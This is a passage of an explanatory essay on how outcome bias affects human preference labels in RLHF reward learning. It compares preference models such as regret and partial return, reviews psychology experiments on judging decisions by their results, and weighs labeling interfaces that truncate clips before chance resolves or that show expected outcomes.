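# Labeling interfaces that hide outcomes or show alternative ones

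## How luck enters preference labels

Preference-based reward learning is a way to teach an AI system what people want without writing the goal as a formula. A person watches two short clips of behavior, say a delivery van taking two different routes, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to work out a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system might do. The system then trains to collect as much reward as it can. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers also use.

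When chance affects how a clip ends, a reckless route can end well and a careful one badly, and a person who sees the endings may prefer the reckless route. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision. Interface designers can respond in three ways. Truncation ends the clip after the action but before the chance event. A counterfactual display shows expected outcomes, or the outcomes that other chance events or other actions would have produced. An action-quality question asks how good the decision was instead of how good the result was. There is also a reasonable case for showing results, and its strength depends on a detail of the learning algorithm that labelers don't see.

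### From clips to a reward function

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a chain of states and actions. In state s the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The state and action determine the next state if transitions are deterministic, but only the probabilities of possible next states if transitions are stochastic. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) points out that tuning a chatbot on single replies is deterministic, because the prompt and the reply together determine the next state. Transitions are rarely deterministic for robots and game players.

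A segment is a short stretch of this chain: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on up to an end state sₙ. It includes no rewards. The labeler, the person who compares segments, sees only the agent's actions and states. A preference label records which of two segments the labeler chose.

To get from labels back to rewards, the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about which quantity drives the labeler's choices. Call that quantity f. Nearly all work in the field then turns the difference in f between segments A and B into a probability with the logistic rule, which economists and psychologists know as the Luce-Shepard choice rule:

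P(labeler picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%. Multiplying f by a larger scale makes the labeler more consistent. Every calculation below uses a scale of 1.

Learning means searching for the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice the algorithm minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

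loss = −Σ ( μ₁ log P(labeler picks A) + μ₂ log P(labeler picks B) )

The sum runs over all labeled pairs. The weights (μ₁, μ₂) are (1, 0) when the labeler chose A, (0, 1) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. A choice adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. The loss does not determine what f should be, and luck enters through the choice of f.

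### Four candidates for what the labeler is judging

The simplest candidate is partial return, the sum of the rewards received within the segment:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Since Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the idea in 2017, most RLHF work has assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of its rewards. This sum leaves out anything that happens after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash, so the rewards sum to zero. In the other, the car starts on the point of crashing but escapes with a scrape, so the sum is negative. Partial return favors the first clip, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people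 would pick the second.

Their own proposal is regret, the expected reward lost by taking the segment's actions rather than the best available ones. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward if the agent acts as well as possible. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible.

regret = Σ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) )

A segment made only of optimal actions has zero regret, and any other segment has positive regret. Labelers who follow this model prefer the segment with less regret, so f is negative regret. Q averages over everything that might happen next, so the outcome that actually occurred does not affect the score.

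A third quantity, the change in expected return, does count the draw. It takes the reward received in the segment, adds the value of the end state and subtracts the value of the start state:

change in expected return = (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

If each action leads to exactly one next state, this is regret with the sign reversed. Q(sₜ, aₜ) then equals rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), so each step's regret is V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). Adding up the steps cancels every state value between the first and the last, leaving V(s₀) minus the sum of the rewards minus V(sₙ).

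With chance, the two come apart by an amount that one can write down. At each step, define luck as what the agent got minus what the action was worth on average:

luck = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The change in expected return is the segment's total luck minus its regret. Luck averages out to zero over many repetitions, but a labeler sees only one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a map where a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, possibly on top of a sheep, which ends the trip with a penalty of 50. In one pair of clips, the clip that ends in the better place has the higher change in expected return, but the other shows better driving and has lower regret.

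The last candidate makes room for labelers who are wrong about the world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, define the bootstrapped return as the reward received in the segment plus the labeler's own estimate of what will follow. Writing W for that estimate:

bootstrapped return = (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁) + W(sₙ)

The labeler's estimates, W, need not be accurate. Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip it leaves by the left edge, and in the other it walks toward the treasure. A labeler who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around will prefer the first clip. A learner that assumes regret, and assumes the labeler knows the map, can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to an error in W and leave the reward function unchanged. *Misalignment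 from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the logistic form of the model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two bootstrapped returns. If the labeler's estimates are correct and both segments start in the same state, this comparison gives the same result as comparing changes in expected return, since V(s₀) cancels. Luck therefore affects bootstrapped return in the same way, through the state where the segment happened to end.

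### A tunnel and a safe road

A van can reach its customer through a tunnel or along a safe road. The tunnel gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so its average reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The road always gives 4. The trip ends after the reward. The road is the right choice, so the starting point has a value of 4 and taking the tunnel has a regret of 4 − 2 = 2.

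| Quantity | Tunnel, good draw | Tunnel, bad draw | Safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Regret | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | +6 | −14 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return (labeler expects nothing more) | 10 | −10 | 4 |

Luck is 10 − 2 = 8 in the good draw and −10 − 2 = −12 in the bad draw. Subtracting the regret of 2 from each gives the third row.

Suppose people compare a tunnel clip with a road clip. A labeler who judges by results picks the tunnel almost every time it succeeded (99.8%, from a lead of 6) and almost never when it failed, so the tunnel gets about 60% of the labels. A labeler who judges by regret gives the tunnel the same poor score whether it succeeded or failed, and picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), about 12% of the time.

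Suppose the learner assumes that labels follow regret, but they actually follow results. The learner then assumes that the draw cannot have influenced the choice, so it pools the good and bad tunnel clips and finds a 60% preference for tunnels. Using the logistic rule, it estimates that the tunnel is worth about 0.4 more than the road, when it is actually worth 2 less, and the van it trains will take the tunnel every day. Collecting more labels only makes the 0.4 more precise. The size of the loss also hardly affects the estimate. If the bad draw brought a loss of 100 instead of 10, the tunnel would be worth −34 on average and would still be preferred in 60% of the labels.

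The same labels don't cause this problem for a learner that assumes partial return. It treats the good and bad draws separately, inferring that a payoff beats the road by 6 and that a loss trails the road by 14. The averaging happens later, when the agent trains in an environment where the tunnel goes wrong four times in ten. The tunnel's average advantage over the road is then 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 14 = −2, so the van takes the road. Whether a label's sensitivity to outcomes is an error therefore depends on what the learner assumes. This learner needed the outcomes, and hiding them would have done harm.

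The opposite mismatch, training the partial-return learner on regret-based labels, has a less dramatic effect. These labels show that people dislike tunnel clips equally whether the van won or lost, so the learner infers that both endings are worth 2. The van correctly takes the road, but the inferred values would lead it to the wrong choice if the tunnel improved. If someone repaired the tunnel so that the van won 95% of the time, entering would be worth 9 on average, and the van would still take the road.

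Where the clip ends relative to the payment also matters. If every clip stops as the van leaves the tunnel, before the payment, partial return is always zero, but the change in expected return is still +6 or −14 because the end state already reflects the result of the draw. The clip has to end before the draw, not just before the payment, to remove the luck.

### When matching the learner is not enough

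The tunnel example makes partial return look better than it is in one respect. The algorithm can learn that a loss is 14 worse than the road only if labelers make mistakes at the rate a gap of 14 implies, which is less than once in a million comparisons. If labelers are perfectly consistent, it learns only that the payoff ranks above the road and the road above the loss. That ranking is the same whether the payoff is 10 or 15, even though the tunnel is the better choice at 15 and not at 10.

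Knox and colleagues prove this with an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives either a win or −10 at even odds. The risky action is better on average if the win is 11 and worse if it is 9. Noiseless labels based on partial return are identical in both cases, so no number of them can show which action is best. Noiseless labels based on regret differ, because a labeler who judges decisions prefers the risky action when the win is 11, even in the clip where it loses, and the safe action when the win is 9.

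They also ran it with simulated labelers. For each of four combinations of win and loss, they built ten small grids with a safe cell worth 50 and risky cells that gave a win or a loss at even odds. They trained each learner on 3,000 labels generated by its own preference model. The regret learner reached near-optimal behavior on every grid. The partial-return learner did so with a win of 1 and a loss of 50, where the safe cell is better than either result, and with a win of 100 and a loss of 1, where the gamble averages 49.5 and the choice hardly matters. With a win of 1,000 and a loss of 50, it failed on all ten grids, with or without noise in the labels. With a win of 100 and a loss of 1,000, it failed on all ten without noise and succeeded on all ten with some noise. So a partial-return learner can use results as intended and still go wrong when the best choice depends on the sizes of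 the wins and losses.

A regret learner gains more than a partial-return learner from labels that fit its model, but it also loses more from labels that don't. Knox and colleagues tested each learner on labels from both models in 100 deterministic grids. Each learner did best on labels from its own model, but the partial-return learner did better on regret labels than the regret learner did on partial-return labels. The tunnel arithmetic points the same way.

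Results also depend on what the learner assumes about labelers' attitudes to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated labelers who compared a robot's possible moves among pedestrians, each with a spread of 50 simulated outcomes. Some labelers weighed outcomes by their probabilities. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give more weight to losses than to gains and too much weight to rare events. One learner assumed the first kind of labeler and another allowed for the second, and each chose better moves than the other when its assumption matched the labelers. Because the simulated labelers judged whole distributions instead of single draws, the experiment has no outcome bias, but it suggests that a labeler who sees the full odds can still depart from what the learner assumes.

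Cho and colleagues describe another problem that arises when clips come from several agents of different skill. A poor agent sometimes lands in a good state by accident, and a good one sometimes lands in a bad state. If the learner treats every clip as the work of an optimal agent, it will attribute differences in skill to chance. To prevent this, they record which policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) produced each clip, and compute regret from the reward expected if that policy continued unchanged. This corrects the learner's calculation, but doesn't address how a labeler may be influenced by having just watched the van come out of the tunnel with 10.

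### What people do when they know the odds

The best evidence that people let results affect how they judge decisions comes from psychology research that predates RLHF by decades. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) separated this bias from reasonable uses of results. A bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision if the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Results also help people learn unknown odds. For example, drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck helps someone estimate its share of red cards, which they would already know for an ordinary deck. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects the odds, told them that the decision-maker had no further information, and varied only the result. Stating the odds also excluded hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it had been likely.

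In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a 55-year-old man has a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students afterward whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said they should not showed the bias too.

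A second experiment, with 41 subjects and a scale from −30 to 30, found gaps of 3.5 to 5 points in medical cases. It also tested whether a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against the decision, which could explain the gaps. Ratings of the arguments fit this explanation only for surgery that a physician had chosen.

Their third experiment most closely resembles the tunnel case. Forty subjects judged choices between money gambles, with a fair roulette wheel deciding every result. In one case, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Subjects rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The average gap between ratings after wins and losses was 9.9 points on the 60-point scale, about twice the largest gap in the second experiment, even though the result of a fair roulette wheel gives no information about whether the choice was good. Ratings also depended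 on what the rejected option would have paid.

The remaining two experiments ruled out some other explanations. One was that people use "bad decision" merely as shorthand for a decision that ended badly, so in the fourth experiment 29 subjects also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, knowing that someone else performed the surgery. After Baron and Hershey excluded the answers of people who thought outcomes ought to count, success still added 2.9 points to the decision rating and 3.4 points out of 100 to the predicted competence. In the fifth, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate bet on their behalf, and nobody saw the same case with two endings. In one version the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after losing than after winning, so the loser had made the better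 decision. Yet when the classmate had won, 13 students became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing, while when the classmate had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

These samples were small and mostly students at one university. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version. Decisions that ended well scored 1.78 on average, and decisions that ended badly scored 0.68. In standard deviations, the gap was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the original showed each person both endings and the repeat showed only one, but the effect is clear and large.

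The replication is harder to interpret than its headline result suggests, for two reasons. First, neither it nor the original study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the data can't show whether success inflates ratings or failure depresses them. Experiments that hide luck from evaluators are better suited to answering that question. Second, most participants thought they should take the outcome into account. Asked whether one should, they averaged above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people leaned toward no, and even they rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations with a wide margin of error. For most of the sample, then, judging by results looks more like a considered view of what a good decision is than a mistake. A labeler who holds that view will not notice the problem unless the interface draws attention to it.

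None of these subjects compared video clips, and a shift on a rating scale does not convert into a share of preference labels. The tunnel example gives a rough sense of how much bias it would take to change a ranking. If half the labels follow results and the rest follow regret, a learner that assumes they all follow regret still ranks the road first, but it estimates the road's lead at about 0.6 instead of 2. The ranking flips only when roughly four in five labels follow results. Milder bias makes the learned reward function less accurate without reversing this decision, but a smaller share of such labels is enough to flip a ranking when the true gap is narrower than 2.

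### What human labels fit best

Knox and colleagues also tested the preference models with people. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and 1 for each coin, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, 1 for each roadblock, and a small amount for each move. Each worker played a few rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 labels from 50 people remained.

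Regret predicted these labels better than partial return did. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, where guessing scores 0.69. The regret model gave the labeler's actual choice a typical probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%, both modest. A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the start state, the rewards and the end state, reached a loss of 0.55. Its weights imply that people counted the value of the end state almost as heavily as the rewards along the way (0.94 to 1) and the value of the start state about half as heavily.

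The regret model's advantage carried over to learning. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 labels, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial-return model. With several hundred labels or more, both models nearly always led to near-optimal driving. This comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels purely to help that model. With the first batch alone, the partial-return model led to driving far worse than random, while the regret model's results were close to perfect.

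The 1,812 labels show that people consider where a clip leaves the agent as well as the rewards in it, but the experiment can't establish whether their labels are free of outcome bias. Chance played no part in the delivery game. Every move led to exactly one place, so regret and change in expected return were equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, two of whom had led the earlier study, make this point themselves and propose treating the two as separate models from then on. In a game where chance decided where a van came out of a tunnel, a labeler who looked beyond the rewards might be judging the decision to enter or the place where the van came out.

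Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize good decisions and will prefer the better decision even when a worse one has the better outcome. They suspect that people can label by either the quality of the decision or the appeal of the result, and that training and interface design can influence which they use.

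## The case for ending the segment before chance resolves

A result can't sway a labeler who never sees it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Putting On Blinders Can Help Us See More Clearly* makes this point about hiring, where hiding applicants' names keeps the names from biasing whoever reads the applications. Ending a clip before chance resolves likewise keeps luck from biasing the labeler. If the clip stops as a van enters a tunnel, the labeler judges the decision to go in without knowing how it turned out.

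The other remedies work only if labelers cooperate. Labelers have to read a display of expected outcomes and give it weight, or understand a question about the decision and keep answering that question for hundreds of clips. Truncation doesn't depend on their effort or opinions, so it would work even on people who think outcomes should count, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants did.

No published study appears to have tested truncating clips in preference-based reward learning. In the closest work, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer labelers toward a chosen preference model by displaying the relevant quantity beside each clip, training the labelers, or rewording the question, but they did not shorten the clips. The case for truncation therefore rests on logic and on an economics experiment in which some evaluators saw a die roll and others did not.

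### Where to cut and what to show

The designer first has to find the point where chance acts. Programs that play games of chance already mark it. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Stochastic AlphaZero, a version of the game-playing program AlphaZero that splits each turn in two. The player's action leads to exactly one "afterstate", and chance then turns the afterstate into one of several possible next states. In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles and the game then adds a new tile in a random place. The afterstate is the board after the slide and before the new tile. For the van, the clip should end at the afterstate, when the van is in the tunnel and could still come out anywhere.

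Sometimes footage can't show an action without also showing its chance outcome. If a robot on ice tries to step north and may slip, any footage of the step also shows whether it slipped. The clip then has to freeze before the step and show the command, for instance as an arrow.

Regret can still be calculated from a clip that ends at the afterstate, because it doesn't depend on what happened next. Knox and colleagues designed regret that way because chance can make a bad action, such as buying a lottery ticket, turn out better than the best one. Partial return can't be calculated from such a clip because it includes the reward r(s, a, s′), which nobody can know until chance has determined s′. Truncation therefore suits a learner that assumes regret but not one that assumes partial return.

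Truncation also changes what a labeler who cares about prospects is judging. In a full clip, that labeler follows the change in expected return, which includes luck. If the clip stops after the last action, the end state is missing and the best substitute for its value is the average over the draws, Q:

change in expected return, truncated = (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₂) + Q(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) − V(s₀)

With a single decision, there are no earlier rewards, and this becomes Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₀), which is regret with the sign reversed. Labelers who judge prospects and labelers who judge decisions then give the same answer, so learning from their labels doesn't require knowing which kind of labeler gave them.

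The labeler also needs the odds. A labeler who has to guess them will prefer the tunnel whenever the guessed chance of success is above 70%, the point where the tunnel's average reaches the road's 4. In a real project, nobody has written down the rewards yet, so the caption has to describe events: the van comes out near the customer six times in ten and far away four times in ten. The labeler then decides how good or bad each event is. Truncation is therefore easier to deploy than a display of regret, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could provide only because they knew the true reward function.

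A designer who wrote the simulator can read the odds from its code. Otherwise, the odds might come from past records or a trained model. Stochastic AlphaZero, for example, learns to estimate which chance events can follow each afterstate and how likely each one is. If the estimated odds are wrong, the labels will be wrong in the same direction.

Research on hiring gives another reason to show labelers something in place of the hidden outcome. *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) discusses American policies that stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. After these policies took effect, discrimination against Black applicants increased, presumably because employers used race as a clue to the missing record. A labeler who can't see how the tunnel trip ended might likewise use the tunnel's darkness as a clue to the ending.

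Finally, the cut must not reveal the outcome. Christiano and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Some of their simulated robots' episodes ended early when the robot fell over, which gave the algorithm information about the task even though it couldn't observe any reward. They removed all variable-length episodes and, in the robot tasks, replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. A labeler could pick up the same kind of clue just as easily if, for example, only the failed tunnel trips stopped early.

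The rule for where to cut should therefore use only what is known before the draw, and it should apply to every clip, including the safe road, where chance plays no part. If the road clip shows the delivery but the tunnel clip stops before its outcome, the labeler compares a completed delivery with an unfinished trip. The road clip should stop once the van is committed to the road, with a caption saying that the delivery is certain. It helps if both segments in a pair have the same length, as Knox and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues already assume, and the same starting point, as the latter assume. The designer should also check for smaller clues to the outcome, such as a running score or a progress bar that shows how much of the video is missing.

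### The tunnel with the ending removed

When the clip stops before the outcome and the caption gives the odds, the labeler compares a tunnel worth 2 on average with a road worth 4, and picks the tunnel about 12% of the time. A labeler who saw full clips and judged by results picked it about 60% of the time.

A learner that assumes regret can use the 12% without correcting it. It correctly infers that the tunnel is worth 2 less than the road, and the van it trains takes the road. With full clips, the ranking depended on what share of the labels followed results, and it flipped at roughly four in five. With truncated clips, this share no longer matters, because the labelers who would have followed results don't see them.

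Truncation removes one error, the influence of the particular draw, but labelers can still differ from the ideal labeler in other ways. Someone who dreads losses may value the tunnel at less than 2, as some of the simulated labelers in Tung and colleagues' study would, and someone may misjudge what follows the cut even when the caption is accurate.

### When chance acts at every step

The tunnel has only one random draw, but many tasks have one after every action. In 2048, for example, a new random tile appears after each slide. Cutting the end of a long clip does little there, because it removes only the last draw.

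Suppose a clip shows three tunnel trips in a row, each with the same odds. Relative to the average, each trip either adds 8 to the total or subtracts 12, giving a standard deviation of 9.8. The standard deviation for all three trips is 17.0. Cutting the clip before the last trip lowers this to 13.9, so the clip still shows most of the variation due to chance. With ten such trips, cutting before the last one reduces the standard deviation by only 5%.

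The full solution is to show one decision per clip. The labeler sees a situation, two possible actions and the odds of each action's outcomes, and the clips stop before the outcome. The next pair starts from wherever the van ended up. That starting point reflects earlier luck, but both clips share it, so it can't favor either one. The learner can add up the regret from the separate decisions afterward, since a segment's regret is the sum of the regret at each step.

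Ending segments early takes more comparisons to cover the same behavior. It also gives another reason to avoid a partial-return learner, because Knox and colleagues proved that when segments contain only one transition, partial-return labels may fail to identify a reward function that leads to the right behavior, no matter how many labels there are.

An easier compromise is to cut only before chance events that could reverse a comparison. If a delivery van's travel time varies by a few seconds at each traffic light, that variation will rarely change which route a labeler prefers, so the clip can run through it. The clip would still end before the tunnel, where chance could change that preference. A designer needs only a rough idea of the stakes to tell these cases apart, and usually has one before any learning begins.

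### Evaluators who could not see the die

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, compared hidden and visible luck directly. They recruited 266 undergraduates at two American universities and assigned each to be an evaluator or a worker (the paper calls them principals and agents). Evaluators won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of their winning numbers. They began with one winning number, and the worker could buy up to four more at 50 cents each from a budget of $13. The evaluator could then fine the worker up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the fine.

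The evaluator always saw exactly how many numbers the worker had bought. This was the worker's whole contribution, so the die roll gave the evaluator no further information about it. Players changed partners randomly and anonymously over 13 rounds, so they could not build reputations, and everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

In the "Full" condition, 33 evaluators saw the roll before setting the fine. A worker who bought nothing, and whose evaluator lost, paid $1.99 on average. Each number bought lowered the fine by $0.36, and a winning roll lowered it by $0.67, almost as much as buying two numbers. In the "Hidden" condition, another 33 evaluators saw the roll only after setting the fine, and each number bought lowered the fine by $0.57.

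These estimates imply the following average fines. They come from a straight-line fit, so the values for the hardest workers fall slightly below zero, though real fines could not be negative.

| Numbers bought | Luck visible, evaluator lost | Luck visible, evaluator won | Luck hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.99 | $1.32 | $2.10 |
| 2 | $1.27 | $0.60 | $0.96 |
| 4 | $0.55 | about $0 | about $0 |

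When evaluators could see the roll, a worker who bought nothing and got lucky paid $1.32, about the same as the $1.27 paid by a worker who bought two numbers and got unlucky. An evaluator comparing the two would have had almost no preference between them. With the roll hidden, the first worker would have paid $2.10 and the second $0.96.

The table also suggests that success inflates ratings for some workers and failure depresses them for others, which Baron and Hershey's design could not show. When workers bought nothing, evaluators who couldn't see the roll fined them about as much as evaluators who had lost, so good luck was reducing the fines for lazy workers. When workers bought four numbers, the hidden-roll fines matched those from evaluators who had won, so bad luck was increasing the fines for diligent workers. This reading is tentative because the $0.11 difference between the two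 conditions' starting levels ($2.10 and $1.99) has a standard error of $0.39.

A designer can count on truncation to remove the effect of luck on evaluations, and it may also make evaluators pay more attention to the decision. Evaluators who haven't seen the roll can't respond to it, so no statistical test is needed to show that truncation removes the $0.67 effect. The evidence that they also pay more attention to effort is weaker. Their response to effort was $0.36 with the roll shown and $0.57 with it hidden, a 58% increase that the paper's introduction rounds up to "twice". The difference has a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if hiding the roll made no difference. Brownback and Kuhn assigned conditions to whole sessions instead of individuals, and when they allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.13.

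Fining workers for bad luck also discouraged those who were already doing everything they could. When a worker had bought fewer than four numbers, an extra dollar of fine led that worker to buy 0.12 more in the next round, but fining a worker who had bought all four led to about 0.2 fewer.

### Judges with nothing at stake

These evaluators had just won or lost money, unlike a hired labeler. Their bias might come from disappointment, in which case labelers would not share it. Brownback and Kuhn tested this with 99 people recruited online, whose own earnings did not depend on the roll. Each person judged 16 combinations of effort and luck and paid 10 cents for every dollar they took from a worker.

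The online judges, who had no money at stake, fined an unlucky worker who had bought nothing $1.06 on average. A winning roll lowered the fine by $0.28, and each number bought lowered it by $0.20. For these judges, as for the evaluators with money at stake, good luck had the same effect as a 1.4 standard deviation rise in effort. Hiring neutral labelers therefore does not remove the need to hide the result. None of the online conditions forced the roll to stay hidden, so the 58% figure comes only from the evaluators with money at stake.

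Another 100 people saw one round of a worker's choices and guessed how many numbers that worker bought on average across all 13 rounds, with a $1 bonus for a close guess. Good luck raised their guesses by 0.16 numbers, even though they knew what the worker had done in the round they saw. Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people treat the result as further evidence about the worker, although it adds nothing once the worker's effort is known. In their model of this mistake, an observer who has seen a worker buy two numbers would guess about 0.11 higher after a win than after a loss, somewhat less than the average gap they found.

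If luck changes what people believe about the worker, telling them to ignore luck may not help much. The judges in this experiment may have thought they were judging effort all along.

### Why labelers should not get to choose

A milder form of truncation would stop the clip before the draw but include a button to play the rest, which labelers worried about bias could ignore. In Brownback and Kuhn's similar "Commit" condition, evaluators saw the worker's effort and then chose whether to see the roll before setting the fine. Depending on the round, looking cost them 25 cents, was free, or earned them 25 cents.

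About 90% of evaluators looked when it was free, and 30% paid to look. Oddly, only 70% looked when the experimenters paid them to. Evaluators were also somewhat more likely to look when the worker had bought nothing or all four numbers, the cases where the right response was clearest. Brownback and Kuhn think the evaluators were searching for a result that would justify the fine they had in mind.

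The choice seems to have made judgments worse. In this condition, each number bought lowered the fine by only $0.07, compared with $0.36 when everyone saw the roll. Good luck still lowered it by $0.29, though that estimate is uncertain (p = 0.06). The neutral online judges looked less often, though 72% still looked when it was free and 22% paid to look. Brownback and Kuhn also report that these judges avoided basing their fines on luck when they controlled what they saw, so the option may do less damage with neutral labelers.

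Letting someone with an interest in the result decide whether to show it is no better. In the "Force" condition, workers decided whether the evaluator would see the roll. They revealed 85% of good rolls and 46% of bad ones, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a good one. Showing a win lowered the fine by $0.44, while showing a loss did not clearly raise it. Brownback and Kuhn suggest that evaluators had come to associate a hidden roll with a losing one.

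If some clips in a set run to the end and others stop early, labelers may assume that an early stop means a bad outcome, even if the designer never intended it as a signal. Anyone who can choose which clips run to the end, such as a developer who wants a system to look good, can also bias the labels without altering any clip.

Fath's eight studies help explain why people look. Participants could look at names, photographs and past scores, not the results of chance, so the studies are evidence about the decision to look and only indirectly about outcome bias. In one, 804 people watched a video of someone doing a pattern-recognition task and estimated how well that person had done. Some could first choose to see a profile of the person, which included a poor score on an unrelated math test. Of these, the 48% who looked gave an average estimate of 64%, while those who declined estimated 70%,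 close to the true figure of 69%. The gap was nearly the same when Fath assigned people to see or not see the profile.

Ignorance of the risk explains little of this. In another study, 45% of people chose to see a performer's profile, but only 10% of a separate group said that someone who wanted to be unbiased should look. Those who looked mostly gave curiosity as the reason. A later review, *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025), also cites curiosity, along with mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is.

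Wanting to be fair didn't stop people from being influenced by information they had seen. Fath asked 203 people to rate a candidate for a social media job and let them choose whether the résumé should include a name and photograph. Everyone then saw the photograph. Half saw a man who looked to be in his 30s and half saw a man who looked to be in his 60s, with identical qualifications. People who had asked not to see the photograph rated the younger man 4.79 out of 7 and the older man 3.77, a gap as large as the one among people who had asked to see it. This suggests that hiding an ending from labelers works better than relying on their sincere intention to ignore it.

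Fath also tried to persuade people not to look. Offering a bonus for accuracy had no effect. Asking people to consider first whether the profile would make their estimate more accurate reduced looking from 55% to 45%. Among 803 people with management experience, asking first whether they *should* see a candidate's name and photograph reduced looking from 38% to 22%. That is a large drop for a single question, but at that rate about a fifth of labelers would still watch the ending.

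Labelers may resent clips that always stop at the interesting moment, and one of Fath's findings suggests that letting them see the rest after a first rating might help. When people could choose to see a candidate's name and photograph after a first rating, the share who wanted them beforehand fell from 44% to 21%. In a related condition, people rated the candidate without that information and were then unexpectedly offered it. Most accepted, but only 19% revised their ratings. The older candidate scored higher when people saw the photograph after a first rating than when they saw it before (5.65 against 5.05), although the younger one still scored higher than the older one.

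A labeling interface could therefore promise to show how each trip ended, provided that it locks the label first. It should probably wait until the whole batch is complete, because a labeler may see dozens of clips of the same van, and the outcome of one trip could affect how they label the others. Brownback and Kuhn's evaluators in the Hidden condition learned the roll after every round, but they never knowingly met the same worker twice. When people guessed workers' average effort, one lucky roll influenced their view of all the other rounds.

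## The case for showing expected or alternative outcomes

Truncating clips works poorly when chance acts after every move, and it doesn't suit a learner that assumes partial return. A counterfactual display keeps the whole clip and shows expected or alternative outcomes beside it.

Labelers who know the odds don't need the ending to judge how risky the tunnel is. But Baron and Hershey's subjects and Brownback and Kuhn's evaluators knew the odds, and results still swayed them. A useful display therefore has to draw some of the labeler's attention away from the ending, and displays differ a good deal in what they emphasize.

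### Four displays for one tunnel

An expected-value display reduces each action to one number, 2 for the tunnel and 4 for the safe road. This makes the quality of the decision the most visible thing on the screen and spares the labeler the arithmetic. But it also hides the risk, because a labeler who sees only the 2 can't tell whether the tunnel always yields 2 or varies between extremes.

A full-spread display shows every possible outcome with its odds. For example, it might show a row of ten small vans, six near the customer and four far away. This makes the risk easy to see, but the labeler must still weigh the outcomes and may put too much emphasis on losses or rare events.

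The designer could instead replay the same action with new random draws. Beside a clip of a successful trip, the labeler might see a second van enter the same tunnel and come out far away. This shows that the trip could have ended differently, without requiring the labeler to reason about probabilities.

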